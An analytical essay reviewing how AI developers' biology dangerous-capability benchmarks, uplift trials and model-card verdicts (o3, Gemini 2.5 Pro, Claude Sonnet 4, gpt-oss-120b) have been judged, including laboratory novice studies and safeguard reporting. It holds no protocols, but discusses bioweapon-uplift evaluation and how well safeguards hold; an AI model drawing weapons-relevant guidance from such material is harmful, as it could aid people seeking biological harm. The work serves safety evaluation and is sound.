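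In the invented example from the first section, a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before any test, and passing an easy test raised this to 32%. If models have since improved so that 99% of dangerous models and 97% of harmless ones pass, passing raises the chance only from 20% to 20.3%.

Even so, the developer can no longer point to a failed test in its card and needs another argument for the new model's safety. The 20% may also be out of date, because the improvements that saturated the test could have made the model more dangerous by an amount the test can't measure. Ho and Berg reach the same view without numbers, treating a poor score as a good sign and a high one as "highly ambiguous".

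"Saturated" is used in two ways, which has caused some confusion. It can mean that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good models from better ones, or that models have outscored experts, so a developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic called VCT, the virology test, saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the virologists' average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8% and they found it implausible that errors in the questions could account for the whole gap between that and a perfect score.

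Both seem right. VCT could still show that one model was better than another, but not that a model had less knowledge than a virologist. A developer could try to use it as a rule-out test again by raising the threshold to, say, 80%, but would then have to explain why a model that scores 70% cannot help a novice much. That would be hard when specialists score 22%.

Ho and Berg considered VCT substantially more informative about real danger than LAB-Bench or WMDP, the other two benchmarks that developers used most. VCT's questions often include images, and SecureBio tried to choose ones whose answers are not online. Many depend on tacit knowledge that would matter to someone making an animal pathogen. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and its makers did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. Its ProtocolQA section uses artificial errors, which may not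 resemble the ones people make in the lab. Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions were like science-quiz questions, possibly because WMDP's makers wanted a tool for removing hazardous knowledge from models more than a measure of laboratory skill.

Few harmless models would pass a test that was both hard and relevant, so passing one would be stronger evidence of danger. For this reason, Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on VCT made it somewhat more credible that models could help amateurs, though they were wary of inferring this from any multiple-choice test.

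### LAB-Bench in two successive cards

Anthropic retired LAB-Bench as a test and later brought it back. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, published in February 2025, Anthropic ran ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios, SeqQA and FigQA, a test of interpreting scientific figures. The threshold was to match or exceed human performance on all four. The model scored slightly above its predecessor on each, and Anthropic wrote of LAB-Bench that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation".

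Three months later Anthropic ran the same four parts for the Claude 4 card, with the same threshold. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human score on three but fell substantially short on FigQA. Claude Sonnet 4 was "nearing the human baseline". Both models were below the threshold under Anthropic's all-four rule, though the company did not say so outright. It also did not repeat that the test had stopped being valid. Anyone who read only the newer card could take the result as mild evidence of safety, a use Anthropic had rejected in February.

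This may have been an oversight. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic called VCT saturated and wrote that a METR programming test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. But Anthropic may instead have changed its mind about LAB-Bench, and the scores give some support for doing so. Sonnet 4 beat Sonnet 3.7 on three of the four parts and was still only approaching human level, so Sonnet 3.7 had presumably been below human level on at least some of them when Anthropic declared the test saturated.

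The rule that a model must reach human-level scores on all four parts seems a bigger problem than the missing sentence. A model with expert knowledge of protocols, DNA sequences and cloning stays below the threshold if it reads figures badly, even though a novice who wants help with a laboratory procedure may have no figures to show it. Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold if Anthropic had required human-level scores on only three of the four parts.

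The practical effect was probably small. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4 anyway. When it explained why Sonnet 4 did not need them, it relied on red-teaming, the uplift trial and longer virology tasks, and did not mention LAB-Bench by name.

Anthropic lowered its VCT threshold between the same two cards. In February, a model had to perform consistently at expert level in every branch of virology the test covers to cross the threshold, which no single expert could do. In May, a model only had to match the experts' average. Sonnet 3.7 had already done that, so Anthropic was in effect conceding that the test could not clear any of its new models.

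When models outscore experts on a benchmark, a developer can still compare each new model with the previous one. Anthropic did this with SecureBio's creative biology questions, which concern the more advanced danger of novel weapons. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Sonnet 3.7 scored 41% and Opus 4 scored 45%, each plus or minus roughly ten points. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not much more capable than Sonnet 3.7. It did not treat the result as strong evidence against danger, because it warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small improvements may carry models past an important threshold without any single comparison showing it.

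### The case that tests overstate the danger

Other critics think high scores have caused too much worry. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence and concluded that it did not support the popular concern. They describe a biological attack as a chain of stages from a harmful intention, through an idea and genetic data, to a living agent that someone must grow, test and release. A chatbot that supplies information helps mainly with the early stages, because the later ones require equipment, materials and laboratory training. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

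Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether language models help people gather information or plan an attack. One, from 2023, gave chatbots to small groups of students but had no internet-only group for comparison. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 included internet-only groups, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full statistics. They concluded that harm from AI in biology was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

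This review makes a stronger case that evidence was missing than that models gave no help. Studies of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, and these tested models that companies have long since replaced. They also measured written plans, so they share the weakness that Peppin and colleagues see in other tests. Three of the four involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. Some of the people who wrote the review work at Cohere and Mistral AI, which build language models and would benefit from lighter rules, though others work at universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

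The argument about later stages is stronger, but a model that helps only with planning can still multiply the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of amateurs with a harmful aim can produce a workable plan and 1% of those can carry it out, so that 1 in 1,000 succeeds. If a model raises the first figure to 30% and leaves the second unchanged, 3 in 1,000 succeed. The hard laboratory stage keeps the danger low, but the model has still tripled it. This matters because developers mostly define their thresholds by how much a model helps. The sceptics' case would be stronger if the laboratory stage were close to impossible for a novice, or if the people a model helped with planning were the least able to do the practical work.

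The sceptics' objection also doesn't make a failing score less useful, since a model that lacks the knowledge still can't help much. The sceptics agree on this with Righetti and other critics of below-threshold verdicts, but the two groups disagree about how likely danger is in the first place.

Developers have used the sceptical argument too. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said the model was starting to match or beat people on several automated tests, but cautioned that this might not carry over to the real world, partly because some routes to a weapon require tacit knowledge that standard benchmarks don't cover. This is reasonable, but Anthropic had little evidence of its own about how far a lack of tacit skills would hold someone back. It said it was unsure how much these skills mattered compared with knowledge, and that some of the experts it surveyed thought the barrier might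 be overstated.

### Epoch AI's defence of Anthropic's precaution

Ho and Berg accepted that developers' tests did not settle the question of real danger, because they leave out hands-on skills. But they thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of these skills, because virologists who discuss the risk do not seem to rank them far above other difficulties. Some tacit knowledge is also not physical, and a test like VCT can measure it, so a high score should make a sceptic at least slightly more concerned.

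A well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble secretly, and existing tests barely address this obstacle. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to such facilities, and that an attacker might not always need one. They also quote Norwood, who argued in 2025 that a weapon-maker must test designs repeatedly in the physical world and that this is a "significant pinch point". They grant that these objections have some force, but tests that would answer them are so hard to run that, in their view, waiting for such tests may be asking too much.

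Overall, they judged that the published tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stronger safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025. These judgments are consistent because Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer rule out the danger, and the weakness of the tests is a good reason to accept that claim.

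This reasoning could apply to every later model. If a developer has only easy tests, it will eventually be unable to rule out danger for anything it builds, and its precautions will depend more on how good its tests are than on how dangerous its models are. Ho and Berg therefore wanted harder tests, including laboratory trials, which a company might run every six months if it could not run one for each release. They warned that even these trials could mislead. A trial may overstate how much a model helps if the task is too simple or the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may understate the help if it is too short or its participants are less determined than a real attacker.

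### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A trial of this kind began less than two weeks after Ho and Berg published their review. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models.

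The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: pipetting accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out methods and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

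| | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Pooled estimate for a "typical" task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Slightly fewer people completed all three with models than without, but the numbers are too small to show much. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of success. By a standard formula, they would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

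After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get more from the data. This gave the estimate of 1.42 and an 85.5% probability that models helped at least somewhat. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the preregistered main result. It also assumes that success on one task gives information about success on the others.

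According to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic's 2.8× limit for acceptable risk refers to uplift in a "real-world" trial. The intervals for both the core sequence and the typical task end at 2.62, below that limit. The pooled analysis gave only 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, which suggests that gains on single tasks did not multiply over the whole project. By this measure, mid-2025 models, including Opus 4, were probably within Anthropic's limit.

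Anthropic had no such result when it decided on its precaution in May 2025, so the result does not make that decision a mistake. The comparison is also loose. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to plan how to acquire them. In Anthropic's own trial, Opus 4 had helped most with that kind of planning. Hong and colleagues also split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Their control group had the internet of 2025, while Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023.

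The results for single tasks don't fully support either side of the argument about benchmarks. Growing cells supposedly depends on hand skills and a trained eye, which novices normally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded, and models seemed to help more with this task than with any other. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. This suggests that sceptics have overestimated at least one physical barrier.

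Models did worse at helping novices assemble DNA than benchmark scores might suggest. Opus 4 had matched or beaten human experts in Anthropic's tests on Cloning Scenarios, a benchmark that tests something close to this task, and Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for such scores. But the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials when novices used them. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right things, and slightly fewer of them finished the task.

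Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The groups with and without access both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with access found the models less helpful at the end of the trial than near the beginning.

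A more patient or skilful user might have done better. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so some of its members might have finished if given more time. Hong and colleagues say their result is not an estimate of the worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the major AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. Righetti, by then at METR, was one of the trial's two senior authors. He had been among the first to question a verdict that a model fell below the risk threshold, so his involvement makes it harder to dismiss the trial's fairly reassuring result as the industry's own.

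### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. Participants answered questions and wrote code, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tests, novices with models were reportedly 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

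The 4.16 figure is probably an odds ratio, because Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way. They also report that models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. This is still a large gain, and the interval excludes no effect by a wide margin. On VCT, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert virologists' 22.2%.

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

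It is also unclear how much the novices contributed. On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than the novices using models. On LAB-Bench, for example, the model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. If a model can answer most of a test by itself, a novice who copies its answers will do far better than one without it, so the uplift in such a study partly measures the model's benchmark score again. The study does add evidence that untrained people can get much of this knowledge out of a model. About 90% of those with models gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

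The result is somewhat less precise than it looks. Only ten people, all from outside the sciences, did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between using models and not using them. Another 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. This is enough to compare many answers but not to show how much novices differ from one another. Several of the researchers work at SecureBio, so they have an interest in showing that scores on its tests matter.

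Models did not help on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, which may have left little for a model to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. So this exception does not show that long tasks in general are too hard for novices using models.

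The two studies are compatible. Models could greatly improve a novice's answers while doing little for his chance of finishing the work in a laboratory, where one wrong order can cause days of delay. But the results can't be used to calculate how much of a benchmark gain carries over to laboratory work, because the people, the tasks and the time allowed all differed. Hong and colleagues tested something closer to what most thresholds describe, but they left out planning and acquisition. Zhang and colleagues could measure only knowledge and computer work, and they say it is an open question whether the gains carry over to the laboratory.

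As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, specialised biology systems that made fewer errors in sequence analysis had appeared. There also appear to be no published laboratory trials of trained biologists with and without models. This may be the larger gap, because Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns capable teams and a skilled user is more likely to notice when a model is wrong.

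## Below-threshold verdicts set against the reported scores

Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped novices only a little in the laboratory. Developers had no such result when they judged those and earlier models, and relied on written tests and expert opinion. Critics objected most to the verdicts on o1-preview, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

Critics of a below-threshold verdict may mean that it is false, because the model can do what its developer denies, or that it is unsupported, because the published results would look much the same whether or not the model was dangerous. An unsupported verdict may still be true. Critics sometimes make both claims without distinguishing them. Stein-Perlman wrote that the results for o3 "seem to suggest that o3 does have dangerous bio capabilities", and added that they certainly did not rule this out. The second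 statement is much easier to defend, because it requires only showing that evidence of safety is missing, while the first requires evidence of danger.

### O1-preview and the unfinished laboratory study

OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" in September 2024, reasoning that making a biological threat takes hands-on skills the model could not replace. It gave the same rating to the versions with and without safety training, so the rating did not depend on the model's refusals.

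Hardly anyone disputes that making a weapon takes manual skill, but it is unclear whether a model that only produces text can make up for a novice's lack of it. OpenAI's study with Los Alamos might have answered this, but the company released o1-preview before the study was complete and shared no preliminary results. The model did not clearly fail the multiple-choice tests that OpenAI used in the meantime, except perhaps Cloning Scenarios, which Righetti thought the least relevant.

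Some of the other evidence in the card fits poorly with the verdict. All six biologists who questioned o1-preview for a week found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offers. Two said it helped them significantly with information they would not have found online, and two said it helped to organise results and explain technical protocols in more detail for a layman. Because the biologists were experts, their answers mainly support the "medium" rating, which concerned help for experts, but a novice would presumably value plain explanations of protocols even more. The biologists also found that the model often made up citations and struggled with details in very long protocols, and some of them preferred the internet for narrow questions.

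OpenAI called the model's help for experts a possible "leading indicator of future developments", so it evidently did not believe that text can never teach a person delicate manual work. It could have used that claim to defend its verdict without any test, but the claim would also clear every later chatbot, however good. Seven months later, OpenAI repeated the "leading indicator" phrase in its summary for o3 but left out the sentence about hands-on skills. All four biology tests in the o3 card were question-and-answer tests, so no laboratory result in that card explains the omission.

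The verdict on o1-preview was probably true, since novices with much stronger models did not clearly do better in Hong and colleagues' trial. But OpenAI could not have known this in 2024, and Righetti had claimed only that OpenAI's evidence did not show whether the verdict was true.

### O3 "on the cusp"

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in any category, so OpenAI's framework did not require a Safeguards Report for them. OpenAI also wrote then that several biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It had added protections anyway, and the launch versions consistently refused the operational planning steps in its long-form biology test.

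Stein-Perlman was only partly right to say that one of the four tests in the card was close to saturation, as OpenAI admitted, and that o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three.

| Test | Individual experts | O3 against individuals | Expert consensus | O3 against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, one correct answer | 40% (average) | Above | Not given | |
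| ProtocolQA, written answers | 42% (median) | Below, with one exception | 54% | Below |
| Gryphon questions | 63% (80th percentile) | Above | 80% | Below |

The exception on ProtocolQA is a version of o3 that could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI gave no human score for the long-form questions. It reported only that versions of both models without refusals scored above 20% in each of five categories and seemed able to combine information across all five.

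The ProtocolQA result, which Stein-Perlman's summary gets wrong, is some evidence for OpenAI's verdict. The evidence is fairly weak, because a novice could gain a lot from an adviser slightly worse than a typical PhD scientist, and one version did reach that level. Stein-Perlman's suggestion that o3 was dangerous goes further than the scores support, because even GPT-4o beat the human average on the virology test. His more modest claim, that the results did not rule out danger, seems correct.

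"On the cusp" is also a harder claim to support than "well below", because a developer must know fairly precisely where a threshold lies to say that a model is just under it. OpenAI didn't publish the scores that would have put o3 over. It also described its test results as a lower bound on the models' abilities, so a model that measures just under the threshold may well be above it. OpenAI also warned that its 95% intervals could be too narrow, because they reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same questions but not all of the variation between questions.

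Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later guessed that there was a 35% chance that o3 would, in retrospect, fit OpenAI's description of High. On that estimate, OpenAI's verdict that o3 was below High was probably correct, but the tests had not ruled the danger out.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and "key bottleneck stages"

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published results only for six multiple-choice tests, without human scores. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, safe even if stronger, or both.

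The verdict depends on the words "consistently" and "completely", for which the company gave no standard, so adding the expert scores, as Reed and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. A model could help a novice a great deal without helping consistently or completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five difficult stages and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. He completes the project about 3% of the time. If a model raises his chance at each stage to 80%, he completes it about 33% of the time, roughly ten times as often. But he still has a 20% chance of failing at each stage, so few people would call the model's help consistent.

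In an earlier post, Stein-Perlman quoted a version of the verdict that referred to "all key bottleneck steps". On this wording, a model is below the threshold if it fails to help with even one of those steps. That can be a good argument, because one impassable step stops the whole project, but only if a novice could not get past the step some other way. Google DeepMind did not address this condition in the passages Stein-Perlman quoted.

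The company was more definite about hacking. It disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, apparently by solving 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set, and that a revised version might reach the Critical Capability Level within a few months. Stein-Perlman still complained that the company had not stated its thresholds. By his account, it disclosed nothing comparable about biology.

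This verdict is the hardest of the four to check. The six tests could not rule out expert-level knowledge, and the red-teaming that might have justified the verdict was private. The public evidence therefore does not support the verdict, but gives little reason to call it false.

### Claude Sonnet 4 and the comparison with Opus 4

Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company must apply a higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below one. A critic who shows that the below-threshold verdict for Sonnet 4 is unsupported has therefore also shown that Anthropic should have applied the higher standard.

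In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests, which set a higher bar and are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. On the long virology tasks, in which a model must design a workflow and laboratory protocols from start to finish, a score under 50% rules the danger out, a score over 80% rules it in, and a score in between requires "additional evaluation". The table compares Sonnet 4's results with Anthropic's own cutoffs.

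| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% out, over 80% in | 55% | Between |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% out, over 80% in | 63.5% | Between |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average expert score | Above it | Reached |
| LAB-Bench subset | Human level on all four parts | "Nearing" human level | Below |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Below |
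| Planning trial | 2.8× | 1.70× | Below |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | No fixed line | Some improvement, not enough to increase harms | Below, in the experts' view |

Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on the two virology tasks. Anthropic said these scores raised its concern, and wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but a below-threshold verdict should be based on the rule-out threshold. Sonnet 4 scored above that threshold on both tasks, so the results were inconclusive under Anthropic's own scheme.

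The red-teaming and the planning trial could count as the additional evaluation, and both supported the verdict. The trial is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was "likely less capable". The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the verdict. Stein-Perlman's complaint that Anthropic had not explained how it reached its conclusion is slightly unfair, since the company cites the red-teaming and the trial in its summary. But Anthropic didn't explain how it weighed them against the two virology tasks, or why the model counted as sufficiently far below the threshold.

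He was also right about Anthropic's repeated point that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison would have cleared Sonnet 4 if Anthropic had shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it had not. A model that is weaker than one that may be dangerous can still be dangerous itself.

In the planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Suppose we know only that serious danger begins at some score between 25% and 100%, and we treat every score in that range as equally likely. The chance that Opus 4 has reached it is (63 − 25) / 75, or about 51%. For Sonnet 4 it is (42 − 25) / 75, or about 23%, which is still not a clear pass. To justify a clear pass, Anthropic needs a good reason to think the danger begins at a higher score. Its limit of 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%, provides that reason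 only if its unpublished threat analysis is sound.

Noosphere89, the commenter who defended high thresholds, made the opposite mistake of not seeing how Anthropic could consider one of the models dangerous and not the other. A threshold can lie between two models, and a company can reasonably find it easier to conclude that the weaker one falls below it.

The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 supports Anthropic's verdict better. Anthropic had already decided that Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger safeguards, and Deloitte's red-teamers found that Sonnet 4 performed similarly. But Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the virology tasks and in the planning trial, and the argument can be no stronger than the earlier verdict it relies on. The evidence for the Sonnet 4 verdict is the most substantial of the four cases, and the verdict may well be right, but the evidence does not clearly rule out a need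 for the stronger safeguards.

### What a decision rule would look like

A decision rule would specify which tests count, what score matters on each, how the results combine and what happens if they disagree. The o3 results show how much depends on it. Here are two rules that OpenAI might have adopted:

- Treat a model as High if any version of it matches individual experts on at least two of the three tests with a human score.
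- Treat a model as High if it matches the expert consensus on both tests that have one.

O3 is High under the first rule and below High under the second. A company could reasonably choose the first if it worries about novices having any expert-level adviser, or the second if it thinks written tests overstate models' abilities. A reader who has all the scores but not the rule can't tell whether OpenAI had a standard or, if it did, whether it applied that standard correctly.

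How a developer combines test results can matter as much as the threshold for each test. In a hypothetical example, a developer runs three independent tests, and a dangerous model has a 90% chance of crossing the threshold on each, while a harmless model has a 30% chance. The outcomes are as follows.

| Call a model dangerous if it crosses the line on | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
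|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 73% | 3% |
| At least two | 97% | 22% |
| At least one | 99.9% | 66% |

The strictest rule misses more than a quarter of dangerous models, even though each test alone catches 90% of them. Anthropic's requirement that a model reach human level on all four parts of LAB-Bench is a rule of this kind. Real tests overlap, so the differences between the rows would be smaller in practice. But when a company publishes thresholds for single tests, as Anthropic does, readers also need to know how it combines the results.

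Reed and colleagues concede that developers may be right to prefer a holistic judgement, because the science is young, nobody knows how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and it is hard to specify such a judgement in advance. GPT-4o shows how a fixed rule can go wrong. It outscored individual experts on the virology test and the Gryphon questions, so under the first of the two rules above OpenAI would have had to treat it as High. OpenAI had rated it "low", and no one seems to have thought that absurd. A committee that could consider all the evidence would reach a more sensible answer than the rule.

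A developer could reduce this problem by first trying a rule on its older models. If the rule flags GPT-4o, the company can raise a threshold or drop a test before it assesses the next model. It should not make these adjustments after seeing the new model's scores, when it has a release planned and a commercial reason to find the result acceptable. The indicative set of results that Reed and colleagues propose leaves room for judgement. A company that departed from it would only have to explain why, and outsiders could then assess the explanation.

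### The move to precaution in mid-2025

From May 2025, developers increasingly stopped claiming that their best models were below the threshold. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted by Ho and Berg). Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found the model was below the threshold.

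Weak tests support this position but undermine a claim that a model is safe. The drawback is that the developer has to build and run the safeguards. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make a model's very large files harder to steal. Its classifiers, programs that filter out dangerous biological content, use some extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

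OpenAI moved more gradually. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), it planned to convene nonprofits and government researchers in July and hoped to expand its work with the US national laboratories. That month it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and run code. In the model card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

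Stein-Perlman reported in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025) that the agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. If so, OpenAI reached different verdicts on o3 in April and the agent in July from much the same results, and a reader could not have predicted the July verdict from the scores. The agent's tools may have made it more useful in ways that the tests missed. OpenAI may also have become more cautious, or may have had its safeguards ready by then.

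About three months after Anthropic's decision, Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. He therefore turned to their safeguards, which have to prevent people from misusing a model through the company's own service and from stealing it and running it without protection.

On misuse, he thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their classifiers were fairly robust, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind had given almost no information about its safeguards. xAI had announced "filters" without explaining what they were, and he noted that its model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, although this might have been intentional.

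He was more critical of security against theft. He used a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs up to SL5, the level needed to keep out states. He thought current models needed SL3 because criminals might steal and publish them. Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which he believed but considered inadequate. OpenAI had not said which attackers it could withstand, so he guessed that it was slightly above SL2. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals, but its standard excluded insiders with access to the systems that process the model. It had added this exclusion shortly before the standard took effect, and he presumed this was because it could not have met the earlier version.

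He acknowledged that some of this is guesswork, and he thought nearly all the risk would come from more powerful future models. His complaint about the reporting was much the same as before, except that some companies now asked readers to trust unexplained safeguards rather than an unexplained verdict about what a model could do.

A precautionary verdict also tends to carry over to later models. In its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Opus 4.1 as a precaution, without a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic requires one only if a model is "notably more capable" than the last model it fully assessed, which means a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements. Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. By 2026, Anthropic was also treating Claude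 Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and giving it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

A developer can't take this kind of precaution with an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't filter their questions or withdraw it, and guarding the weights against theft is pointless because they are already public. If the developer can't rule out danger, it has to withhold the model or accept the risk. OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which it released after concluding that the model was below High.

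Greenblatt approved of OpenAI's decision to ask outside experts to comment on its tests, and he thought the selection of experts was reasonable and did not look cherry-picked. He thought the experts were probably mostly happy with the quality of the tests once OpenAI had adopted their recommendations, but he could not tell what they thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation. Experts can agree that a company ran its tests well without agreeing that the results justify a release.

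Greenblatt did not think the tests ruled out that gpt-oss-120b had reached the High threshold. He put the chance that it would, in retrospect, meet that threshold at about 25%, which he called "plausible but unlikely". He accepted that the tests showed fairly strongly that the model was not much more helpful for biology than other open-weight models. But he thought the absolute level of risk mattered more, because if each company needs only to show that its model is no worse than what is already available, all companies' models can become more dangerous together.

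Despite his doubts, he tentatively supported the release. He estimated that it would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, a figure that could come from, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that killed 20 million people. But he expected it to save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research. Redwood, his own organisation, was likely to benefit. These are one person's rough guesses, and he gave no calculation for the 2,000.

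One commenter replied that the model posed almost no risk because OpenAI had tuned it to do well on benchmarks. On unfamiliar private tests, it reportedly did worse than o4-mini and some much smaller models, and it often made things up. Greenblatt found this plausible and said he had looked only at the published tests. If the commenter was right, the verdict was correct and the benchmark scores overstated the model's ability. Another commenter, who had worked in a laboratory, argued that no existing test could predict the risk well because they all left out skills such as pipetting without contaminating a sample.

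Greenblatt considered gpt-oss-120b about as capable as o3 or o4-mini on the published tests. OpenAI judged o3 below High in April, ChatGPT agent High in July and gpt-oss-120b below High in August, although all three apparently had similar scores. Differences in tools and real ability may justify these verdicts. But OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because it could not rule out the danger, so it needs to explain why it could rule it out for a similar model a month later, when no safeguards would be available if it was wrong.

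### Whether the tests change decisions

At the end of his post on the 2025 model cards, Stein-Perlman wrote that "maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter". In theory, a company learns of a danger from the tests and can respond. He did not expect the results to much affect companies' safeguards or what they trained and released, and he doubted that governments made much use of them. He published his criticism because companies were interpreting their tests badly and nobody else had written about it.

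The Claude 4 models are some evidence against Stein-Perlman's pessimism. Anthropic released them on the same day with different safeguards and attributed the difference to their test results. However, Anthropic also wrote that it had "proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, partly so that it could refine the safeguards before it needed them. It had already anticipated that it might take this step when it launched Sonnet 3.7. The tests may have had more influence on which model got the safeguards than on whether Anthropic introduced them. OpenAI's decisions fit Stein-Perlman's view better, because its verdict changed between o3 and ChatGPT agent while the scores stayed roughly the same.

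## Reviews of 2026 verdicts that rest on expert judgement

By spring 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as if they had crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, states this less firmly than the third-party account suggests. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, but it applied its real-time filters anyway because Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts a lot of time. With the filters in place, it mattered less whether the model had really crossed CB-1.

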